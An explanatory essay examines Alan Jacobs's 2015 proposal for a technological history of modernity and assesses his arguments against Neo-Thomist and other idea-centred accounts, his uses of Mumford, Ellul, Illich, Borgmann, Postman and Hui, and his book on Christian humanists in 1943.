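# Alan Jacobs's Proposed Technological History of Modernity

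## What does Alan Jacobs propose, and which accounts of modernity does he reject?

In a series of blog posts in June and July 2015, the American literary scholar Alan Jacobs called for a technological history of modernity, which nobody has yet written. Modernity here means the social and intellectual order that arose in Europe from the late Middle Ages and the sixteenth century onward. Jacobs argued that writers who try to explain that order give most of the credit and blame to philosophers and theologians, and too little attention to printing, the post, trade and the other material conditions of life. He wanted a history of who made particular technologies, who used them, and how they affected people.

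Jacobs has taught at Baylor University in Texas since 2013, after nearly three decades at Wheaton College, according to his curriculum vitae. He writes for both literary scholars and fellow Christians, and told the Jesuit magazine America that he had to learn to "code switch" between them. The 2015 posts appeared on Text Patterns, his now retired blog at The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society. They are quick and combative, and Jacobs says more than once that he is sketching claims he has yet to support.

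### Three stories about the modern world

In The New Atlantis on 1 July 2015, Jacobs sorted the influential explanations of modernity into three kinds. In what he calls the Emancipatory account, Europeans recovered classical learning, especially the Skeptics and Epicureans, and used it to free themselves from superstition and a power-hungry church. His example is Stephen Greenblatt's *The Swerve*, a prize-winning book about the rediscovery of an Epicurean poem by Lucretius. In the Protestant account, scholars relearned the biblical languages and recovered a gospel that priests and Scholastic philosophers had obscured for centuries. Jacobs says this story underlies N. T. Wright's huge studies of Jesus and Paul.

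The Neo-Thomist account treats both liberations as a tragedy. In this account, the medieval church had its flaws, but by the time of Dante and Thomas Aquinas it had achieved a unity of thought, feeling and action that helped people of high and low rank, and the rebels threw that unity away. Jacques Maritain and Etienne Gilson developed the account most fully in the early twentieth century. Jacobs sees it continuing in the work of the Catholic historian Brad Gregory and of Radical Orthodoxy, an English theological movement.

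Any two of these parties can unite against the third. Neo-Thomists and Protestants both deplore the Emancipators' irreligion, for instance, while Neo-Thomists and Emancipators agree that Protestants are neither properly religious nor properly secular. But all three accept a premise that Jacobs takes from the title of Richard Weaver's book *Ideas Have Consequences*. In their view, the ideas that matter most for who Westerners are today are philosophical and theological, and they emerged from an argument among the learned about five hundred years ago.

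Jacobs thinks all three stories are wrong. He argues that university scholars wrote them, and that such scholars overrate the influence of other scholars. This bias may well explain why they would find the mistake tempting, but it can't show that they have made one. Martin Luther was a university professor, and few historians would say that scholars have overrated his influence.

The better arguments come from Jacobs's longer quarrel with the Neo-Thomists, whose story he had summarised six months earlier in *accounting for modernity* (2014). In that story, Aquinas finds a proper place for pagan philosophy inside Christian theology. John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham then weaken this synthesis with nominalism, roughly the view that general words such as "humanity" do not pick out any shared nature existing outside the mind. Luther, who was trained in nominalism, destroys the synthesis.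 Thomas Pfau's *Minding the Modern* contains a recent version of the story, which The Immanent Frame's *Minding hermeneutics and history* (2014) summarises as a contest between two ancient traditions, one that joins reason and will in morally responsible persons and one that separates them. The second starts to grow with Ockham in the fourteenth century and speeds up with Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth.

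Jacobs had six complaints. Some were theological, as he did not admire the Thomist synthesis and would not want it back. Others were historical, such as the complaint that Gregory and Pfau write as if there were one modernity when there were many. His fourth complaint grew into the 2015 proposal. He granted that ideas have consequences, but said that so do the organisation of universities, the rise of the nation state, and the technologies that let people communicate, travel and trade.

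By the following summer he had turned this into a challenge, asking in *ideas and their consequences* how exactly an obscure dispute among a handful of men at the University of Paris restructured the politics and economy of the West. He said he could never get an answer, and that his opponents seemed to picture nominalism as an airborne virus. The question is fair, and at least one version of the story, Pfau's, starts from a weak account of Ockham. Commonweal's reviewer, who knows medieval philosophy, counted six citations of Ockham's own text in the book's twenty-two-page chapter dealing with him, plus one taken from a secondary source. The reviewer also found some of the claims about both Ockham and Aquinas dubious.

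Jacobs says he sees no reason to think the nominalists had any impact whatever on later culture. This goes well beyond the reviewer's point, since Ockham may have been influential even if he is thinly documented.

### Luther, Kant and their printers

Jacobs's rival candidate for a cause of modernity is an edition of Paul's letter to the Romans that Luther had a local printer make for his students. It had no commentary and left wide margins for their notes. Jacobs calls this "infinitely more important for the rise of modernity" than anything Ockham or Scotus wrote.

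In a New Atlantis post on the scholar Walter Ong, Jacobs describes how university students learned before they had clean texts with margins to write in. Books were scarce in a medieval university, so teachers initiated students slowly into their responsible use. The disputation, a formal debate, was both a social ceremony and a display of technical mastery, and it trained eye, ear and voice together. Clean texts with room for notes introduced students to a different technology and a different way of belonging to a community of readers. Jacobs calls the general pattern, in which a small local change has very large results, the "Luther's print shop effect". His account of this change is the closest he comes in these posts to a worked example of the history he wants, and it is a good one because a historian could check each step.

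The technological explanation still leaves a role for ideas. One of Jacobs's readers pointed out that the historian Heiko Oberman describes Luther as an avowed disciple of Ockham, which would mean the philosophy came before the printing. The objection is awkward for Jacobs because he had himself held up Oberman as the scholar of nominalism whom Neo-Thomists ignore. A press can also print a Bible with commentary as easily as one without, and printers had been doing so for decades. Luther chose to leave the margins blank, and he presumably had a view about how students should read scripture.

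Jacobs's proposal was prompted by a book he liked, *The World Beyond Your Head* by the philosopher Matthew Crawford. Crawford argued that the present inability to attend to anything for long has its roots in the Enlightenment. He allowed that digital technology contributes, but he saw the crisis as "the coming to fruition of a picture of the human being". In his account, that picture is centuries old, centers on the free individual will, and owes much to Immanuel Kant.

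In The New Atlantis in June 2015, Jacobs replied that this "has things backwards". He claims that Kant and the attention economy, the trade in capturing people's attention and selling it, have a common cause, which is not quite a reversal because he doesn't claim that the attention economy produced Kant. In his account, printing, publishing and international postal delivery made a thinker like Kant possible, and the same features of technological modernity produced the attention economy. He also makes the bolder claim that the attention economy would work just as it does now if Kant had never lived.

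The first claim is plausible. Kant hardly left the neighbourhood of Königsberg, and he knew the wider world through what printers and carriers brought him. His 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?" defines the public use of reason as the use a scholar makes of it before a reading public, and a reading public on that scale needs presses. But when two things share a cause, one may still have influenced the other. Kant depended on print, so he was not a first cause, but his ideas may still have had effects once they were printed, and print is what would have made those effects possible. Another reader objected to Jacobs by quoting the same essay, in which Kant says that free thought gradually influences how a people thinks and eventually the principles of government.

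Jacobs gives no evidence for the second claim. One way to test it would be to compare places that have the same devices and advertising businesses but a different philosophical inheritance, and see whether attention fares any better there. Even a result in Jacobs's favour might not refute Crawford, who blames a view of the human being that several Enlightenment thinkers helped to form, most of which would remain without any one of them.

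Jacobs takes a general rule from W. H. Auden, who used to say that the social and political history of Europe would be the same if Dante, Shakespeare and Mozart had never lived. Auden was talking about artists, and he may be right about them, but Jacobs extends the remark to philosophers, for whom it seems much less plausible. James Madison, for example, cited Montesquieu by name when he defended the separation of powers in the *Federalist*.

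Jacobs and Crawford may disagree less than the post suggests. A reader pointed Jacobs to an interview in which Crawford warned against separating philosophy from its wider culture.

### The Oppenheimer Principle

Jacobs proposes that what he calls the Oppenheimer Principle, rather than philosophy, drove modernity. He had introduced the principle shortly before, in a New Atlantis post about prosthetic limbs and child-rearing. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, explained his motives at his McCarthy-era security clearance hearing: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." People argue about what to do with it, he said, only once it works. Jacobs takes this as the working rule of technocracy, meaning rule by technical experts or by technical standards of success. He says such a regime aims at empowerment rather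 than restraint.

Jacobs first criticized a Berlin body hacker who saw no reason for human bodies to keep their familiar shape, and a philosopher who called the importance of biological parentage largely a social construction. He doubted that such arguments move anybody to redesign a body or a family. He thought people do it because they can and adopt the theory later to justify it. He added that those who look forward to such a future always imagine themselves as the controllers rather than the controlled.

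In the June proposal, Jacobs extends the principle from prosthetics to the whole of modern history. He writes that it has shaped the world far more powerfully than "any of our master thinkers", and that those thinkers are themselves its products. In his argument, the principle provides a motive for technological change that does not come from Kant or Ockham, and philosophers only explain what engineers have already done.

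There is little evidence that technical sweetness played so large a role. Even the atomic bomb was built partly for other reasons, including the fear that Germany would build one first. The Kant example depends on printing and the post, and Jacobs never shows that technical sweetness drove the development of either. Johannes Gutenberg borrowed heavily and hoped to sell books, and early postal routes carried princes' dispatches and merchants' letters.

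A stranger difficulty is that Jacobs calls the principle part of an ideology, and an ideology that changes the world is an idea with consequences, so one can ask where it came from. Pfau would trace it to Ockham, since he thinks the will began to separate from reason with Ockham, and a rule of acting first and reasoning afterwards looks much like that separation.

Some readers took this for technological determinism, the doctrine that machines alone determine the course of history. Jacobs denied this in The New Atlantis two days after setting out the three stories. He had been reading the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris, who argues that the mind extends into the things people use, as a blind man's perception extends along his cane. Jacobs found this helpful but resisted the further suggestion that things have intentions of their own. He wrote that people make technologies for certain purposes.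 Either the makers hold social and political power or the technologies pass to those who do, who then use them in society. Everyone else, in his account, can accept the defaults or try to use the tools in ways their owners never wanted.

That account is sensible and more modest than the slogans around it, and it brings purposes and politics back into the story. Jacobs had already conceded that scientific, technological and economic ideas are ideas too, so his dispute is over which ideas have mattered most. He thinks they are the ones closely tied to materials, tools and money.

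### What the history would look like

Jacobs's models are mostly very long. The closest is *Science and Civilisation in China*, a series of twenty-seven books published between 1954 and 2008, which Joseph Needham began and edited for decades. The next closest is Lynn Thorndike's eight-volume *A History of Magic and Experimental Science*, which Jacobs regards as now outdated but part of the story he wants told. He also names Paul Starr's *The Creation of the Media*, Roy Porter's medical history *The Greatest Benefit to Mankind*, and the field of book history, which studies how people have made, sold and read books.

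When readers recommended Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Neil Postman, Jacobs answered in a follow-up note for The New Atlantis that these were valuable critics of technocratic society who had not written this kind of history. He wanted a history of "the creation, implementation, and consequences of specific technologies" from the sixteenth century to the present, though his July post starts the story earlier, in the later Middle Ages. He later added that the history should be told "in light of a theological anthropology", The New Atlantis' phrase for an account of human nature drawn from theology.

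Jacobs calls for both many histories and a single one. On 1 July he says that the grand narratives should go and that other grand narratives should not immediately replace them. He asks for "more particular, less sweeping" stories and uses the plural "histories". Two paragraphs later he regrets that Porter, the person best suited to "telling the whole story", died too soon, and insists that somebody must tell it. In the June post he had also called for one "really comprehensive and ambitious" work.

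Needham's series suggests that many specialists could write closely about particular crafts and sciences inside one large frame. But careful monographs alone will not establish Jacobs's claim that technologies were "infinitely more important" than the debates of the schoolmen. That claim is as sweeping as anything in Gilson, and only a history that weighed the two kinds of cause against each other could support it. A reader who had been through graduate school in history remarked that academic historians had already given up big stories for ones so minute that connecting them to anything larger seemed impossible. If that is right, there are already plenty of particular histories, and the hard part is connecting them.

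Jacobs's models also complicate his thesis. Needham's main question was why modern science arose in Europe when China had been ahead in so much technology. Chinese craftsmen were printing books many centuries before Gutenberg, but no Reformation followed. Starr, whose subtitle is *Political Origins of Modern Communications*, gives a large role to political decisions about the press and the post. Both books suggest that the printing press has different effects in different societies, and that people's beliefs may be one of the reasons. Neither book refutes Jacobs, who wanted his history to be "sociological through and through".

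### Privacy, Charles Taylor and the Baptist in Texas

A reader of the July post took this point furthest, arguing that modern societies keep elite opinion about ultimate questions from governing ordinary lives, and that this barrier is itself a modern invention that depends on ideas such as privacy, autonomy, liberty and tolerance. In the reader's view, modern institutions last partly because people hold such ideas, so a purely material history would be a much-needed corrective to the usual history of ideas but could never be complete. Jacobs's own example of the mail supports this. A mail service needs roads and horses, but for people to write freely, there must also be some shared understanding that carriers should leave the letters sealed.

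The same reader noted that the philosopher Charles Taylor, who has written at length on the modern self and secularisation, tells none of the three stories. Jacobs's omission of him is surprising, because Jacobs borrows Taylor's vocabulary elsewhere, including the "buffered" self that feels closed off from spirits and outside powers. Jacobs might reply that Taylor is really a Neo-Thomist. The Immanent Frame's *The return of sacred history* makes a similar claim, finding a Neo-Thomist structure and purpose in Taylor's *A Secular Age* and discussing it alongside Gregory's book. But a label that broad would cover writers who disagree about a great deal, which was Jacobs's own complaint about the word "nominalist".

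The novelist Adam Roberts offered a counterexample from his own work. His history of science fiction traces the genre to about 1600 and to Protestant culture's encounter with the new sciences, and he thinks this ancestry explains why the genre still returns to atonement and saviours. He was proposing a line of descent from a five-hundred-year-old theological quarrel to present-day fiction. Jacobs called the suggestion wonderful.

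L. M. Sacasas, a critic of technology, gave the most useful defence of the proposal on 2 July 2015 in The Frailest Thing's *A Technological History of Modernity*. He quoted a favourite line of the cultural critic Ken Myers, that ideas may have consequences but they also have antecedents. To describe those antecedents, he borrowed the sociologist Peter Berger's term "plausibility structures", though he was not sure that Jacobs would approve. The term refers to the social conditions that make a belief seem reasonable to people whether or not it is true. Berger joked, for example, that it is easier to be a Baptist in Texas than in India. Sacasas extended the term from relationships and institutions to tools. In his account, people absorb assumptions about what is possible and what is worth wanting by using their tools every day, and they judge explicit arguments in light of those assumptions.

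Jacobs had asked the Neo-Thomists how a philosophical dispute comes to influence people outside the lecture room, but he had been vague about how a technology comes to influence philosophy. In Sacasas's account, which fills this gap, a tool changes people's habits, those habits change what seems obvious to them, and some arguments then find an audience they would have lacked before.

But this explanation still depends on ideas. Somebody had to work out Baptist doctrine before anyone in Texas could find it easy to believe. By the same reasoning, Kant's picture of the free individual may have mattered a good deal once print and commerce had made readers receptive to it. This view is easier to defend than the claim that Kant made no difference, and Crawford could accept most of it.

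## What does he take from Mumford, Ellul, Illich, Borgmann and Postman?

Jacobs often draws on earlier critics of technology, though in 2015 he set aside Mumford, Ellul, Postman and the Canadian philosopher George Grant as critics of technocratic society rather than historians of technology. He wrote in The New Atlantis that he wanted a critique "that's not afraid to get grease on its hands". It would be closer to *Mechanization Takes Command*, Siegfried Giedion's 1948 study of how machines changed such things as bread, furniture and slaughterhouses, but would have a stronger sense of what human life is for.

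His verdict is reasonable for Grant, and mostly for Postman. It is hard to square with Mumford.

### Mumford's clock

Mumford, an American critic of architecture and cities, published *Technics and Civilization* in 1934. The book follows particular machines and materials across about a thousand years and sorts them into three overlapping phases. People worked mainly with wood, wind, water and glass in the eotechnic phase, with coal and iron in the paleotechnic, and with electricity and new alloys in the neotechnic. Mumford writes about mines, mills, lenses and especially clocks, which he considered the prototype of all other machines. He also thought the clock did more than anything else to make capitalism possible because, as the summary *Technics and Civilization (1934)* (2025) explains, it turned time into something people could transfer.

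This is a history of specific technologies and their consequences. According to the philosopher Yuk Hui, writing in the Ellul Forum (2021), Ellul faulted Mumford and other contemporaries for treating technique and machines as the same thing.

But Mumford is an awkward ally for Jacobs. In his opening chapter, "Cultural Preparation", he argued that people had to become orderly and calculating before they would want machines with those qualities. His chief example is the monastery. Benedictine monks divided the day into fixed hours of prayer, so they had a use for clocks before merchants or manufacturers did. Clocks later spread to the towns, where everyone else learned to live by them. Halton, in *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford (1895-1990)*, quotes Mumford's 1972 description of all his major books as attempts to understand "repeated miscarriages of mind".

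Jacobs could accept Mumford's account of the monks more easily than the Neo-Thomists' account of Ockham. Whole communities followed monastic rules for centuries, and these clearly created a demand for clocks. The Neo-Thomists never gave him a comparable link between nominalism and the modern economy. But the monks kept the hours because of what they believed about God. Mumford's example suggests that theology can shape technology once an institution has made it a daily habit, which is a good reason to doubt that the machines came first.

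Mumford's later work moved further from what Jacobs wanted. Loeb reports in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* that by 1959 Mumford was calling *Technics and Civilization* "something of a museum piece", because he had wrongly assumed that people were losing faith in the machine. In *The Myth of the Machine*, published in two volumes in 1967 and 1970, he argued that the first great machine, which he called the megamachine, consisted of human beings. His example was the workforce that ancient kings assembled to build the pyramids. He thought the megamachine's power depended on people's belief in it, so a historian who looked only at made things would miss it.

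Jacobs shows little direct debt to Mumford. His 2015 note includes Mumford only in a list of names, and his long 2021 essay bringing the critics together never mentions him. Jacobs may have picked up some of Mumford's ideas through other writers. In 1964 Mumford contrasted small "democratic" technologies, which need an active user and leave that user independent, with large "authoritarian" systems under central control, and several of Jacobs's favorite writers make a similar distinction. Loeb notes that both Ellul and Ivan Illich later took up Mumford's idea of the megamachine, and in *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) puts Mumford first in a list of authors who had already made the book's argument.

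### Technique and technopoly

Ellul, a French Protestant who taught the history of institutions at Bordeaux, published his best-known book in 1954. Its English title, *The Technological Society*, is a little misleading, because its subject is what he called technique, which covers far more than machines. It includes all the methods, in any area of life, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency". The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* gives the example of standardized testing in American schools. Once the tests are in place, everyone involved concentrates on finding better ways to meet the standard. Officials, publishers and data analysts build their work around the results, and people stop asking what education is for, although nobody decided that they should.

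Jacobs's Oppenheimer Principle is very close to Ellul's view. Ellul argued that industry and the military adopted automation because it had become possible, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards. He also mocked the pride that "pretends that man's philosophical theories are still determining influences", which is nearly what Jacobs said about Kant. But Ellul considered technique an autonomous system with its own laws, even though people govern individual machines. Jacobs holds that people with social and political power use technologies for their own purposes.

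Ellul also supplies some of the history that Jacobs found missing. He asked why technical methods spread so quickly in nineteenth-century Europe and named five conditions. Europe had centuries of accumulated science, a growing population and an economy that was stable but adaptable. Its people had a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities everywhere, and their society was "plastic", by which he meant that they would give up old taboos and loyalties. For instance, as families and rural districts lost their hold, individuals left for the cities and factory work. Two of the five conditions concern what people wanted or would tolerate, so this is a mixed explanation, like Mumford's. But Ellul seldom discusses one invention for long, and Jacobs's complaint fits him better than it fits Mumford.

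Jacobs's open disagreement with Ellul is about theology. In *should Christians be anarchists?* (October 2025), Jacobs copied out an old notebook entry saying that Ellul thinks Christians should be anarchists because God has renounced lordship in Jesus Christ, whereas he himself thinks they should be anarchists because Jesus is Lord. Ellul's reason, quoted in the review *Anarchy and Christianity* (2010), was that love "cannot be forced, ordered, or made obligatory". Jacobs answers in an undated post, *Ellul and anarchism*, that the Bible repeatedly calls God king. He thinks Ellul has mistaken anarchism, a political idea about how people order their common life, for a truth about the whole cosmos.

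Jacobs would start instead from C. S. Lewis's argument for democracy, that fallen people cannot be trusted with unchecked power over one another. This also fits his distrust of technocrats, since experts are fallen too. In 2025 he did not go so far as to call himself an anarchist, and was confident only that Christians should do more by negotiation and collaboration among equals.

Jacobs takes the word technopoly from Postman, an American media scholar, who used it for a society dominated by its technologies and the people who make them. Postman distinguished it from a technocracy, where older religious and moral beliefs still compete with the new machines. Those beliefs have little influence in a technopoly.

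Postman opens the book with Plato's story of Thamus, an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because it will weaken memory. Postman thinks the king was right about the harm but wrong to overlook the benefits, since every technology is both a burden and a blessing. The benefits and harms often fall on different people. Printing gave schoolteachers about four hundred years of authority, and he expected television to end it. Teachers who welcomed television reminded him of a blacksmith praising the automobile.

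Postman accepted that a society could keep a technology out. But he wrote that "once a technology is admitted, it plays out its hand", because its form largely determines how people will use it. Jacobs's later argument depends on this second claim being false.

### What a tool does to its user

Illich, an Austrian-born social critic and former priest, published *Tools for Conviviality* in 1973. He called tools convivial when people can use them for their own ends and when they strengthen people's relations with one another. The telephone was one of his examples, because callers, not officials, decide whom to ring and what to say. Manipulatory tools serve ends that somebody else has chosen. Illich counted institutions as tools too, and he thought compulsory schooling was among the worst.

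The Canadian physicist Ursula Franklin, whom Jacobs uses just as much, looked at how people divide up work. With a holistic technology, one maker controls the job from start to finish, as a potter does. A prescriptive technology breaks the job into steps, and each worker does one step to someone else's specification. Franklin thought that people who work this way every day get used to obeying, and she called the result a culture of compliance. Her main example came from her own research on ancient metals: more than three thousand years ago, Chinese foundries cast enormous bronze vessels by dividing the work among many workers under strict control.

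Albert Borgmann, a German-born philosopher who taught in Montana, focused more on what people no longer have to do. In what he called the device paradigm, devices deliver a good while hiding the work and skill behind it. A wood stove heats a house, but somebody has to cut the wood and tend the fire, and the family gathers around it. Central heating supplies only the warmth, from machinery that nobody needs to see or understand. As a remedy, Borgmann proposed focal practices, activities that require skill and attention and bring people together, such as cooking and sharing a meal or playing an instrument.

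Jacobs combined these ideas in *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2021). He credits Illich, Franklin, Borgmann, Postman and a few others with a single argument, which he calls the Standard Critique of Technology, that powerful technologies come to dominate the people they are meant to serve. For example, social networks promise connection but encourage mob rule, and facial recognition helps police identify suspects but also lets governments monitor whole populations. Since people cannot do without tools, the argument goes, they should choose convivial and holistic ones. Jacobs treats Ellul and Marshall McLuhan as forerunners who described the technological society before anyone criticized it in such detail. He had already used the same reasoning to argue for the open web over the "walled gardens" of the big social media companies.

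The summary is useful, but its parts are less consistent with each other than Jacobs suggests. He writes that manipulatory technologies collectively "constitute the device paradigm", which then produces compliance. But central heating, a textbook device, does not watch or command anybody. The telephone is convivial by Illich's standard but also a device by Borgmann's, because it delivers a voice and hides everything else. Illich worries about who decides what a technology is for, Franklin about obedience, and Borgmann about lost skill and company. A general critique can combine these worries, but a historian of particular technologies would have to separate them, because one invention can do well by one standard and badly by another.

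### Correct but powerless

Jacobs calls the Standard Critique "cogent and correct" but "utterly powerless" to slow the changes it describes. He says this is because the critics made their case mainly in books, which few people read, and because most people choose whatever saves mental effort and helps them fit in with their peers.

He then lists three developments that carried technopoly forward regardless: ever denser computer chips, lithium batteries and wireless networks. He notes that lithium comes mostly from salt flats in Bolivia, Argentina and Chile, and that mining it directly costs far more. This short passage is the closest the essay comes to the history he called for in 2015. The three developments may also explain the critics' failure better than the public's laziness does, since cheap chips and batteries would probably have spread whatever people were reading.

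"Utterly powerless" is too strong. Lee Felsenstein, who designed one of the first portable computers, has credited Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* as an inspiration. So the critique reached at least one person who built things, though personal computers later spread much of what Jacobs deplores. By Jacobs's own 2015 argument, Kant made no difference to the attention economy and Borgmann was unlikely to make one either, so the critique's wider failure should hardly have surprised him.

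### The village where the tools gather dust

Jacobs's way forward comes from Hui, who was born in Hong Kong and now teaches in Rotterdam. Hui starts from Martin Heidegger, whom Jacobs regards as the philosophical ancestor of the Standard Critique. Heidegger described a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but whose work is now governed by the demand for paper, which makes both the man and the trees stock waiting for use. Hui admires this account but thinks it wrong to assume that technology raises the same question in every culture.

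Hui's alternative is cosmotechnics, the joining of a moral and cosmic order with technical activity, which differs between cultures. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he describes it more simply as "how technology is infused with a worldview". He illustrates the idea with an old Chinese story about a butcher whose knife stays sharp because he has learned to slip it past the tendons and bones. The butcher credits the Dao, or way, rather than his skill or tools, and a duke who hears this says that he now knows how to live.

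Jacobs also draws on the eightieth verse of the *Tao Te Ching*, the central Daoist text, which describes a small community that owns labor-saving tools, boats, carriages and weapons but doesn't use them. Unlike the Luddites, the villagers feel no need to smash their machines, because they enjoy their food, clothes and homes. Jacobs connects this attitude with *wuwei*, or acting without action, and with a gentle humor that he thinks is incompatible with technopoly.

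He finds the same life in *Always Coming Home*, Ursula K. Le Guin's 1985 novel about an invented future people called the Kesh. One of their villages has a terminal connected to a vast artificial intelligence, and most people take no interest in it. Their librarians regularly destroy books because they believe a book is "not information, but relation".

Jacobs prefers this approach to the Standard Critique because it gives people an explicit picture of a good life, while the critics mostly hint at one. That is unfair to Borgmann, whose example of the family table is already such a picture. Jacobs is a Christian and borrows from Daoism as a philosophy rather than as a religion, a distinction he repeats in the blog post *Daoism and Cosmotechnics* (2021). He has defended the borrowing by pointing out that Aquinas borrowed from Aristotle, which is an odd precedent to choose because Jacobs does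 not admire the result.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Jacobs's 2015 argument. Hui argues that particular cosmologies enable and constrain technology, and he rejects the idea that technology is the same everywhere. If he is right, beliefs about the universe strongly affect what people build, which is much closer to the Neo-Thomists' view than to Jacobs's claims about Luther's printer.

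Daniel Cérézuelle, a French scholar of technology, makes a similar objection to Hui in the Ellul Forum. He says it is naive of philosophers to try to save people by replacing one doctrine with another, because desires and myths influence people more than metaphysics does. In his view, Ellul, Illich and Postman felt that something was wrong in their own lives and used ordinary reason to find out what, without needing a new cosmology. He would rather have people with the character to resist social pressure than a new system of thought. In 2015 Jacobs asked the Neo-Thomists how a doctrine reaches people outside the lecture room, and he could fairly ask the same about cosmotechnics.

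Some of what Hui himself writes counts against the village. He complains that people treat non-European thought merely as ethics for regulating the use of technology, and he gives "Daoist ethics of technology" as an example. Jacobs's advice about leaving tools unused looks much like that. Hui also recalls the historian Arnold Toynbee's suggestion that nineteenth-century China and Japan let European technology in because they thought of it as a mere instrument that its users would control. Hui calls that belief a miscalculation, and Postman would have agreed. China also did not have a free choice, since Britain had forced it open in the Opium Wars, and a village can leave its weapons unused only if its neighbors leave it alone.

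Le Guin saw the difficulty. Her Kesh live near a warlike people who try to build armored vehicles and aircraft but fail, partly because their depleted world cannot supply the fuel. The machines behind the Kesh terminal maintain themselves, so nobody in the village has to mine anything to keep it available. Jacobs's readers do not live under such favorable conditions.

The proposal shares the weaknesses that Jacobs finds in the Standard Critique. He faulted the critique's reliance on books, but made his own case in a long essay that was at first open only to subscribers. He also blamed conformity, but the villagers in the eightieth verse don't face this problem because they all ignore the boats together. The first person to ignore a smartphone in a city full of them faces difficulties that the verse doesn't cover. Jacobs does describe the essay, in his post *Cosmotechnics*, as an exploration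 and not a definitive treatise.

Jacobs hopes for "a Daoist culture of coders" and for people who practice *wuwei* to make decisions about lithium mining. He points out that Daoism has been reviving in China and that the 1960s counterculture, which helped form Silicon Valley, was full of Eastern thought. That history may be a reason for doubt, since engineers with access to those ideas for half a century built much of what he objects to. Jacobs grants that the plan needs sages who can make it compelling, and he leaves the question of how to form them for later.

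## Why does he want the history told from a Christian point of view and through literature?

While Jacobs was posting about a technological history, he was also writing *The Year of Our Lord 1943* (2018), a book about five Christians who feared what technology would do to the winners of the Second World War. They were the poets W. H. Auden and T. S. Eliot, the critic and novelist C. S. Lewis, the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain and the French mystic Simone Weil. Jacobs told Kehoe, a former student who interviewed him in the summer of 2018, that the book grew out of a coincidence. Maritain and Auden had both lectured on education in January 1943, and Lewis gave the lectures that became *The Abolition of Man* at almost the same time. Jacobs wondered why they were all thinking about education in the middle of an enormous war.

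Jacobs says they expected the Allies to win and worried that the engineers who were winning the war might run the peace in the same spirit. Eliot wrote that people had begun to look for "solutions in terms of engineering, for problems which are essentially problems of life". The line still seemed apt to Boumgarden (2019) in *Christian humanism in a technocratic world*. In the interview, Jacobs links this worry to the Oppenheimer Principle, saying that the habit of building first and arguing later made the destruction of Dresden and Hiroshima "in a very real sense inevitable". That is too strong, because officials still chose the targets. For example, Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, took Kyoto off the list for the atomic bomb.

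Auden faced a related problem in a Manhattan cinema in 1939. When Polish prisoners appeared on the screen, people in the largely German audience shouted "Kill them!" He was appalled, but could not say why he was entitled to expect anything better. His search for an answer led him back to Christianity.

The five wanted a renewed Christian humanism, which joins the study of literature, philosophy and the arts to a Christian understanding of human dignity and purpose. They hoped that citizens educated this way would resist both dictators and managers. Maritain, Eliot and Lewis hoped to rebuild a broadly Christian society. Maritain addressed heads of state, Eliot the people who advise them, and Lewis the general public. But Auden and Weil, who were younger, thought such a society was gone for good, and they asked whether Christian ideas could still make sense to people who found them foreign.

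None of their plans succeeded. Jacobs concludes that the five came "perhaps a century too late", because technocracy was already so dominant that nobody can foresee its end. He ends with Ellul, who believed the technocrats had won and asked how Christians should live under their rule.

In the 2015 posts Jacobs had complained that scholars overrate other scholars, yet he devoted this whole book to intellectuals. One of them, Maritain, had helped to develop the Neo-Thomist account that Jacobs rejects. But the outcome fits his argument, since five gifted writers explained what a society ought to teach and the engineers prevailed.

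### Did the five really fail?

Reviewers liked the way Jacobs combined the stories of the five careers. Mellor (2018), reviewing *The Year of Our Lord 1943*, called the book "scholarly and subtle" and praised Jacobs for showing how seriously people took these writers at the time. Mellor also noted that Jacobs writes as a believer, and thought the hope of returning Christianity to the center of Western life looked absurd in hindsight.

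David Sessions, then a doctoral candidate in European history, was much harsher in Commonweal. He denied that the five came too late. In his view, their ideas did well in Cold War America because they were convenient. The government was promoting religion against atheist communism, and a general attack on "materialism" didn't threaten anybody building weapons.

Jacobs and Sessions both cite as evidence the covers that *Time* gave Lewis and the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr in the late 1940s. Jacobs says that a decade later, technical men such as John von Neumann, who helped design the digital computer and the hydrogen bomb, had taken their place. Sessions sees the two covers as part of the campaign that made Americans willing to pay for the bomb. His reading fits the 1950s better than Jacobs's does. In 1954 Congress added "under God" to the Pledge of Allegiance, and the United States tested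 its most powerful hydrogen bomb. If Sessions is right, the humanists' ideas did have consequences, though hardly the ones they wanted, which would count against the view that philosophers and theologians change little.

Sessions also found the book's idea of technology vague. Weil had worked in factories and written about who held power there, and Sessions thought Jacobs should have used that work. He insisted that technology is primarily a question of political power. Jacobs had made a similar complaint about other critics in 2015, when he asked for criticism based on practical knowledge of technology.

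Boumgarden, who studies organizations, doubted that a better education would have been enough. He suspected that Facebook would have made the same choices even if Mark Zuckerberg had gone to a Thomist university, because the company's incentives would have been the same.

### Experts who disagree about how to live

A distinguished scientist told Jacobs that the book gave too little credit to technocracy, which might be better than the likely alternatives. In reply, Jacobs revised the book's implied view that technocracy is bad and said that it is impossible.

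Jacobs bases this argument on Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, three 1990s novels about the planet's first settlers. Nearly all of these settlers, known as the First Hundred, are scientists or engineers, and they start quarreling on the voyage out. Sax Russell wants to terraform Mars, making it habitable as fast as he can, while Ann Clayborne, a geologist, wants to leave it alone. They have similar training and know the same facts, but they want different things. Jacobs concludes that scientific knowledge doesn't commit anyone to a particular politics. In an epidemic, an immunologist, an epidemiologist and an economist will each give somewhat different advice, and a political leader still has to judge between them.

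The argument counts against the idea that leaders can simply follow the science, but it doesn't show that experts cannot rule, since aristocrats disagreed constantly and still ruled for centuries. Institutions can also be run by technical standards, as schools are by test scores, whatever their administrators think about the good life. Jacobs himself soon used the word "technocracy" again, complaining in 2021 that the big technology companies run a manorial technocracy, in which everyone else works on land the companies own.

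### Gargantua's letter

In late 2016 Jacobs explained in The New Atlantis what his history would contain. It would describe how technology increased human power in the early modern period and judge that power by a theological account of human nature, particularly of how intellect and will affect each other. The theology gives him a standard for judging whether a change was good, since a historian can show that printed texts changed how students learned without knowing whether the students were better off. The history would also draw on stories, because he thinks narrative art has a "unique ability" to show technology and human nature together.

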